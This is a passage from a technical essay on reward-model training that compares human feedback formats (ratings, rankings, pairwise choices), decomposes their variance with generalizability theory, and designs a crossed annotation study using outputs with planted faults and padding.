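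They also tested what happens if the model is wrong about one channel. In one test, the simulated raters chose almost at random, with a $\beta$ of 0.01, while the model assumed a $\beta$ of 5. For a gap of 1, the model predicted that the better option would win 99% of the time, but it won 50%. In the sparse world, the score of a model trained only on comparisons fell from 80 to 20, while the combined model's score fell only from 100 to 90. The combined model's score held up equally well with noisy ratings and mistimed stops, but bad demonstrations cut it to 50.

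This test mostly concerns random error. Coin flips favour each side equally often, so better kinds of feedback can outweigh them. If simulated raters preferred long routes when making comparisons, they would all push the reward in one direction, and the comparisons would gain influence as their number grew. The experiments contain no such effect because here too all the feedback came from one true reward. A researcher could add one by giving some feature of the behaviour a bonus when simulating comparisons but not ratings. Baur and colleagues leave systematic bias in real human feedback to future work.

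### Picking the format as answers come in

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposed a method for finding the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a limited budget. Evaluators either give one item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two items. After each answer, the method decides which format to use next.

The method tends to use ratings early, because they quickly separate promising items from poor ones. Early comparisons would often waste effort on two items with no chance of selection. Once the promising items are known, comparisons are better at ordering those that are close in quality. The formats can differ in cost and accuracy, and the method picks the question that, per unit of cost, most reduces the expected loss from wrong selections. Near the end, it switches to a rule that considers only how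 the next answer would affect the final selection.

Answers in one format can change what a reward model learns from an answer in another. If raters have preferred A to B, a thumbs-up for B also improves the estimate for A, even though nobody has given A a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The opposite problem is that a method designed only to reduce uncertainty would ask for too many ratings, because ratings give information about the average level of all the items and comparisons don't. Raising every item's estimate by the same amount doesn't change which ones are best, so Goldberger and Rudi designed their rule to ignore what ratings reveal about the average. That is sensible for choosing the best five outputs out of fifty, but a developer who needs to know whether any of the five is good enough still needs to know the average level.

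In simulations, the method beat the few existing alternatives. It too assumes that each item has one hidden utility that produces both ratings and comparisons. If evaluators reward detail only when they compare items, their taste for detail will help decide the winner after ratings have decided which items reach the final round. This would be hard to detect afterwards, because weak items would have mostly ratings and strong ones mostly comparisons. Asking for both formats on a random sample of items would be somewhat less efficient but would let researchers check for this effect.

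### Three remedies for conflict

Suppose the score of output $i$ in format $f$ is

$$s_{if} = a_f r_i + c_f + b_f x_i + e_{if}$$

where $a_f$ stretches the scale, $c_f$ is general generosity, $b_f$ is the format's bonus for a feature $x_i$ such as length, and $e_{if}$ is random error. Developers can average separate models, learn an offset or a more flexible link for each channel, or weight the channels by reliability.

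| Source of conflict | Average of separate models | Learned offset or link | Weights by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Reduces it | Does not reduce it | Reduces it most |
| Generous marking throughout a channel | Leaves it in the level | Removes it | Leaves it in the level |
| Stretched scale | Removes it only if scores are standardised first | Removes it | Removes it only if scores are standardised first |
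| Bonus for length in one format | Dilutes it | Removes it only with a term for length and a trusted format | Dilutes it or makes it worse |
| Bonus for length in every format | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Averaging two kinds of scores requires a common scale. If a developer averaged Wang and colleagues' scores without rescaling them, the Bradley–Terry scores, which span about 36 points, would almost entirely determine the result, because the helpfulness scores span only 4. Even on a common scale, averaging reduces a format effect without removing it. In the example of the short and the long output, the short one is ahead by 1 in ratings and behind by 1 in comparisons, so the average is a tie.

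Weighting by reliability can be worse. In the previous section's invented table, two raters' scores correlated at .50 and their comparisons at .80, because the comparisons shared a bias. Weights in those proportions turn the tie into a lead of 0.23 for the long output. The weights in Metz and colleagues' ensemble have a similar weakness, since a biased prediction can still have low uncertainty. A fitted $\beta$ has much the same problem, because answers that consistently follow a bias look like answers that closely track reward.

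A learned offset handles Ben's strictness, and cutpoints can handle uneven steps in his scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar benefit without estimating an offset. It uses signs of how strong a preference is, such as response time, but compares them only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. If Ana takes 4 seconds over one choice and 9 over another, while Ben takes 12 and 20, the method treats each person's quicker choice as their stronger preference, but does not treat Ana's preferences as stronger than Ben's. In simulations where annotators differed in speed, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. Grouping by annotator does not help with influences that vary within a group, such as text length, since a long text may take Ana longer to read however strong her preference is.

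A channel's link needs a term for length to account for the length bonus. Even then, two explanations fit the example equally well. Either the short output is better by 1 and comparisons add 2 for length, or the long output is better by 1 and ratings subtract 2 for length. As with the weights in the gambling example, the developer can learn only the difference between the formats from the answers, and so has to choose a reference format or use outside evidence.

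Estimating even that difference requires outputs that raters have judged in both formats. If all the ratings concern mathematics and all the comparisons concern poetry, a term for the format will also capture any differences between the two subjects.

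## A crossed annotation study, worked through

To find out how two formats differ, a developer needs outputs that raters have judged in both. A crossed study provides these by having the same raters judge the same outputs in every format. Its data could also be used to fit a multitrait-multimethod model, but no published study appears to have done this with the human feedback used to train a reward model.

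In the nearest precedent, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from three experts' scores. The experts had rated 1,700 summaries of news articles, written by 17 models, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts, rather than formats, served as the methods. Two experts' scores for the same quality correlated between .40 and .81. But one expert's coherence scores correlated .69 with a second expert's coherence scores and .72 with the second expert's relevance scores, which violates Campbell and Fiske's second criterion. One person's habits can't explain this, because the scores came from two people. Either the models that wrote coherent summaries also wrote relevant ones, or both experts confused the two qualities.

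Other work has some of the necessary parts. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the matrix to tests of language models, with paraphrase and translation among the methods, but not to human feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, software that collects ratings, comparisons, rankings and other feedback in one study, though for simulated agents rather than chatbots. Zhao and colleagues collected crossed data on paintings that would suit such a model, but used the data to compare agreement and build combined scores.

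### Outputs with planted faults

Suppose a developer has 60 prompts with four outputs each. For each prompt, two outputs contain a planted fault and two are sound. One output of each kind is short, and the other is padded to twice the length without adding information. The faults are therefore unrelated to length. The fault is a factual error in 40 prompts and a missing safety warning in the other 20. The developer can check the raters' answers against the planted faults instead of relying on more answers.

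Twenty-four raters, including Ana and Ben, judge all 240 outputs for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness in three formats:

- rating, in which they score each output from 1 to 7
- ranking, in which they put the four outputs to a prompt in order
- choice, in which they pick the better output in four of the six possible pairs, so that each output appears twice

Raters use one format per week, with four raters following each of the six possible orders of the formats. In a fourth week, everyone repeats their last format for 15 of the prompts. The interval between repeats matches the interval between formats, so ordinary inconsistency over a week can't be mistaken for a format effect. The software randomises the order of the prompts, the on-screen position of the outputs and the order of the three traits.

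Zhao and colleagues had every expert score the paintings first, so that the comparisons couldn't influence the scores. But with a fixed order, practice or familiarity may explain a difference between the formats. With mixed orders, the developer can test for carry-over. Eight raters make their choices before using any other format. If the choices of people who have already rated the outputs match the ratings more closely than the choices of these eight do, the ratings have probably influenced the choices.

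To separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of seeing outputs together, raters score the four outputs one at a time for half of the prompts and all on one screen for the other half.

Rankings and choices only show how an output compares with others for the same prompt. Before comparing formats, the developer subtracts each rater's average rating for the prompt from their ratings, so that these are relative too, and puts all three formats on a common scale. The ranks of the four outputs still sum to a constant, but raters rank each trait separately, so ranking an output high on correctness doesn't force them to rank it low on harmlessness.

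### People or outputs

In the values surveys, each row of data was a person, and the researchers studied why people's scores differed. For a reward model, each row is an output. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call this freedom to change the object of study the principle of symmetry and credit it to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal. Researchers can use the same crossed data to study how raters differ or how outputs differ, and the variation they treat as error in one analysis may be what they study in the other.

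The change matters a great deal for format effects. Ana's generous marking distorts a comparison between her and Ben, but it doesn't change the order of the outputs she scores. If all raters favor padded outputs when choosing, that reorders the outputs without changing the differences between raters. A developer who used the method variance from a survey of people would therefore correct for distorted comparisons between raters rather than for changes in the order of the outputs.

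Whether disagreement between raters is error depends on what the ratings are for. If Ana likes an output more than other people do, the difference is error for a reward model of the average rater, but part of what should be measured for a chatbot that adapts to Ana. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, argue that the central difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average, a group's preferences or one person's. The calculations below are for the average rater.

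### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s, extends the idea of reliability to several sources of error at once. For one trait, the centred answer of rater $r$ about output $o$ in format $f$ on occasion $k$ is

$$X_{orfk} = T_o + (of) + (or) + (orf) + e_{orfk}.$$

$T_o$ is the output's quality as the average rater sees it across formats. The term $(of)$ is the output-by-format interaction, such as padded outputs doing better when raters answer by choosing between outputs. The term $(or)$ is a rater's personal liking for an output, $(orf)$ is a liking that appears in only one format, and $e$ changes from one repetition to the next.

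The developer can estimate the size of each part by comparing pairs of answers that share some parts but not others. The correlations below are invented, and each answer has a total variance of 1.

| Two answers about the same output | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same rater, trait and format (a repeat) | .85 |
| Same rater and trait, different formats | .60 |
| Different raters, same trait and format | .70 |
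| Different raters and formats, same trait | .50 |
| Different raters and traits, same format | .35 |
| Different raters, traits and formats | .20 |

Answers from different raters in different formats correlate at .50. They share only the trait, so the trait variance is .50. Different raters using the same format correlate at .70, and the increase of .20 is the output-by-format interaction. The same rater using different formats correlates at .60, which is .10 above the trait variance, and that .10 is personal liking. When the same rater repeats the same format, the correlation is .85. Subtracting .50, .20 and .10 leaves .05 for likings that appear in one format. The remaining .15 of the total variance is random error.

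Correlations between different traits are .20 across formats and .35 within a format. The difference, .15 of the format effect's .20, affects all the traits alike, as padding might, and the other .05 is specific to one trait. The correlation between the traits themselves is .20/.50, or .40. Using answers from different raters matters here, because someone who judges three traits on one screen may let one impression affect all three ratings.

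A statistical program estimates all the parts together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives the code for one such analysis, using simulated scores from language models for 120 written requests by learners of English. The factor models described earlier are an alternative. *An Examination of G-Theory Methods for Modeling Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (2011) derives the links between the two approaches, and *Clarifying the Scope of G Theory* applies both to one real dataset to check how closely their results agree.

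Three formats are too few for a good estimate of how much formats differ in general. Shavelson and Webb cite simulations in which stable estimates of some components required at least eight levels of each source of error. In Kishore's example, with three language models, the 95% interval for the variance in their average severity ran from .02 to 4.14. The interval for the interaction between model and request was much narrower, from .13 to .19, because it draws on all 120 requests. With 240 outputs, the developer could likewise estimate fairly well how these three formats interact with the outputs, but would still know little about formats outside the study.

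### More answers or a second format

If each answer about an output comes from a different rater, the parts specific to raters average out along with random error. Together they make up .10 + .05 + .15, or .30. The output-by-format interaction does not average out, because every rater using the format repeats it. The squared correlation between the average of $n$ answers and the trait is therefore

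$$R^2_{\text{one}} = \frac{.5}{.5 + .2 + .3/n}.$$

If half the answers come from a second format with an unrelated effect of the same size, the format variance of the average halves:

$$R^2_{\text{two}} = \frac{.5}{.5 + .1 + .3/n}.$$

When the two format effects correlate at $\rho$, the .1 becomes $.1(1+\rho)$. The table shows how the gain from a second format shrinks.

| Answers per output | One format | Two formats, $\rho = 0$ | Two formats, $\rho = .5$ | Two formats, $\rho = .8$ |
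|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .59 | .67 | .63 | .60 |
| 4 | .65 | .74 | .69 | .66 |
| 10 | .68 | .79 | .74 | .70 |
| Unlimited | .71 | .83 | .77 | .74 |

If the two formats' effects are unrelated, four answers split between the formats are better than any number of answers in one. If the effects correlate at .8, the second format adds only about two points, even with unlimited answers.

A second answer from the same person in the same format helps least. It raises the figure from .50 to .54, because Ana's personal likings affect both answers. A second answer from Ana in another format raises it to .63. Repeats are useful for measuring reliability, but they do little to improve the labels.

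Shavelson and Webb report real data with the same pattern. Two interviewers spoke to each of 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters then scored the survivors' anxiety from each interview. The generalizability coefficient (the expected squared correlation with the score over all acceptable interviewers and raters) was .33 with one interviewer and one rater, and .56 with two of each. Their variance estimates imply that it would be only .48 with ten raters scoring a single interview, because adding raters doesn't reduce the largest source of error, which is how much interviews with the same person differ between interviewers.

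Kishore's simulation shows how an ordinary reliability check can miss this. Five runs of one language model with one prompt agreed closely, with a typical reliability of .93. But the generalizability coefficient of a single score was .74, and averaging five runs raised it only to .78. With four scores from two prompts and two models, it reached .88.

These coefficients also depend on what the developer wants to generalise to. If the developer only wants to know what raters think in these two formats, half of the format variance (.10) counts as part of the trait, and the coefficient for two answers rises from .67 to .80. It rises because the same answers are now used to support a narrower claim.

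### A bias that every format shares

The table uses a known value of $\rho$, but $\rho$ can't be estimated from the answers alone. If two format effects correlate at .5, half of their variance is common to both formats, and that half is counted as trait variance. The estimated trait variance would be .60 and the interaction .10, so the coefficient for unlimited answers in two formats would appear to be .60/.65, or .92, although the true figure is .77. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) mentions a similar problem with panels of AI judges, where correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes.

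Kishore built a bias toward long texts into the simulated language models. With scores averaged over four prompts and three models, the generalizability coefficient was .93, and the correlation with the average of three human raters was .88. The scores did well on every usual benchmark for agreement. The bias appeared only in a separate test, in which the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores for each standard deviation increase in text length.

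That test works if the human raters don't share the bias. In the crossed study, the developer can instead compare padded and short outputs in each format. If padding raises scores in the choice format by 0.6 standard deviations, it accounts for .09 of their variance, because half of the outputs are padded. The comparison also detects a bonus for padding that appears in all three formats. It wouldn't detect biases towards features that the developer didn't vary, such as a confident tone.

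### Weights for two channels

The two formats have had equal quality so far. Now suppose that channel $k$ gives each output an average score

$$S_k = T + M_k + E_k, \qquad u_k = \text{var}(M_k) + \frac{\text{var}(E_k)}{n_k},$$

where $M_k$ is the format effect, $E_k$ is the error in one answer (including differences between raters), and $n_k$ is the number of answers. If the channels' errors and format effects are unrelated, the weighted average $wS_1 + (1-w)S_2$ has an unwanted variance of

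$$w^2u_1 + (1-w)^2u_2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $wu_1 = (1-w)u_2$, and so

$$w = \frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}.$$

Each channel's weight should therefore be proportional to $1/u_k$, where $u_k$ includes both the format effect and the error. Weights based only on retest reliability leave out the format effect.

Suppose the trait variance is .50 in both channels. Comparisons have a format variance of .30 and an error variance of .10, while ratings have .05 and .35. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all the error changes when a rater answers again. The retest reliability is then .80/.90, or .89, for comparisons and .55/.90, or .61, for ratings. Weights based only on random error would be .78 for comparisons and .22 for ratings. The table gives the squared correlation with the trait for three ways of combining the channels, and for ratings alone.

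| | One answer per channel | 100 answers per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | .56 | .90 |
| Equal weights | .71 | .85 |
| Weights from random error only | .66 | .73 |
| Weights from $1/u_k$ | .71 | .92 |

With one answer in each channel, the channels are equally good and deserve equal weights. With 100 answers in each, the ratings' random error has nearly vanished while the comparisons' bias remains, so the best weight for comparisons falls to .15. Weighting by random error alone is then worse than discarding the comparisons. Because the right weights depend on the amount of data, weights set in a small pilot may be badly wrong for the full dataset.

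When the unwanted parts of the two channels have a covariance $c$, the same derivation gives

$$w = \frac{u_2-c}{u_1+u_2-2c}.$$

If $c$ is larger than $u_2$, the first channel gets a negative weight, so the developer should subtract some of its score. This can be correct, but because $c$ can't be determined from the answers, a developer would need strong outside evidence before doing it.

Finding $u_k$ has a similar difficulty. With two formats, the correlations don't determine how good each one is. With three formats and unrelated format effects, they do. Suppose the outputs' averages over many raters correlate at .60 for ratings and rankings, .55 for ratings and choices, and .75 for rankings and choices. The trait's share of the variance in ratings is

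$$\frac{.60 \times .55}{.75} = .44,$$

and the same calculation gives .82 for rankings and .69 for choices. Ratings look much the worst.

But raters see outputs side by side in both rankings and choices, so the effects of these two formats are probably related. If .15 of their correlation of .75 comes from a shared liking for padding, the trait accounts for only .60 of it. The shares then become .55 for ratings, .65 for rankings and .55 for choices. In that case, the original shares were too high for rankings and choices and too low for ratings, because they counted the liking for padding as part of the trait.

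The developer can instead compare how well each format detects the planted faults. Padding is unrelated to these faults, so a liking for it doesn't help a format detect them. If ratings and choices correlate equally with the presence of a fault, the choices' higher agreement with rankings is no reason to trust choices over ratings. This check works best for correctness and harmlessness. Helpfulness includes qualities that the planted faults don't cover, and for those the developer would need other evidence, such as whether users solved their problem.

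### What to do about each pattern

The developer should look at the repeats first, since random error can imitate a format effect.

| Pattern | How it looks in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low retest reliability | Repeated answers correlate weakly | Collect answers from more raters, or improve the instructions |
| Additive format effect | Averages differ between formats, but the order of the outputs doesn't | Pool the answers, with an offset for each format |
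| Trait-by-format interaction | Changing the format lowers correlations more than a repeat does | Correct for the feature responsible, or keep the formats separate |

When reliability is low, adding raters helps only if the average rater prefers one output. If the outputs' averages remain almost equal after many answers, the developer should record a tie or drop the pair instead of buying more answers. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend excluding or downweighting answers with no opinion behind them, and fixing the task when raters misunderstood it. But they warn that asking the same question again misses some misunderstandings, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will have excellent retest reliability.

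Dropping weak preferences removes the close pairs, where the format is most likely to change the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models on only the stronger preferences. When people repeated comparisons, they picked the same output again in 34 of the 46 (73.9%) they had first marked "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had first marked "slightly better", a difference that could be chance.

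An additive effect doesn't change the order of outputs, so the developer can choose the format by price and reliability. The effect matters when a product needs an absolute threshold, for example to block any output below a certain level of harmlessness. Only the uncentred ratings can support such a threshold, and when those ratings are used, differences in strictness between raters count as error again.

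The size of an interaction determines whether its cause is worth investigating. A format variance of .02 alongside a trait variance of .50 would limit the squared correlation to .96, and few developers would pay for a second format to remove so small an effect. If the format variance were .20, the limit would fall to .71, and the cause would be worth investigating. If most of the interaction comes from padding, the developer can add a term for padding to the biased channel and check whether the corrected scores detect the planted faults better.

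Often there will be no evidence about which format is right. Shavelson and Webb advise averaging over a fixed set of conditions if they differ little, and analysing them separately if they differ a lot. Their example is teachers who behave differently in reading and maths lessons, although a head teacher may still want the average. A developer can similarly decide based on how people will use the product. Users of an ordinary chatbot see one answer at a time, much like raters who score single outputs, which is a reason to prefer ratings. Choices are the closer match for a product that shows two drafts and asks the user to pick one.

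### Paying for the study and testing the result

If a rating takes one minute, a ranking three minutes and a choice a minute and a half, each rater needs 13 hours to complete all three formats. With the repeats, the 24 raters need about 338 hours, or roughly $10,000 at $30 an hour. A set of 100,000 choices would cost $75,000 at the same rates. The crossed study is affordable as an addition to a dataset of that size, but it would be a poor design for the whole dataset.

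Leaving out pairs saves money. When Zhao and colleagues used a language model's judgments to plan their study, scores from 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs correlated .986 with scores from all 1,225. The correlation may be lower for human raters, whose answers could be noisier.

For the large dataset, collecting one answer about each of many outputs is usually better than collecting many answers about a few. In simulations, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed number of labels over more items was better for all 15 budgets tested, and clearly so for 14. For evaluation, however, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more answers per item is an efficient way to reach statistical significance. It also notes that public datasets often leave out the rater identifiers needed to separate a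 rater's effect from random error.

A developer can use two formats and still collect only one answer per output. A reward model learns from features that many outputs share, so if the developer assigns formats to outputs at random, the model should learn something close to the average of the two formats' effects. Raters also see each output only once, so an earlier judgment of it can't influence a later one.

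The final reward model needs testing in a format that its training data didn't include. If a model trained on choices outperforms other models on new choices but not on ratings, it has probably learned the format as well as the trait. Rankings are a weak test of a model trained on choices, because raters see the outputs side by side in both formats. The test also needs many prompts. Bansal and colleagues' 553 were too few to establish a matching advantage in the human data, and halving the standard error would take about 2,200.

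Testing the reward model on outputs with planted faults, written for new prompts, would avoid relying on any answer format. The most informative pairs contain a short, correct output and a padded, faulty one. A reward model that scores the padded output higher has learned to reward length over correctness, even if it predicts raters' choices well.
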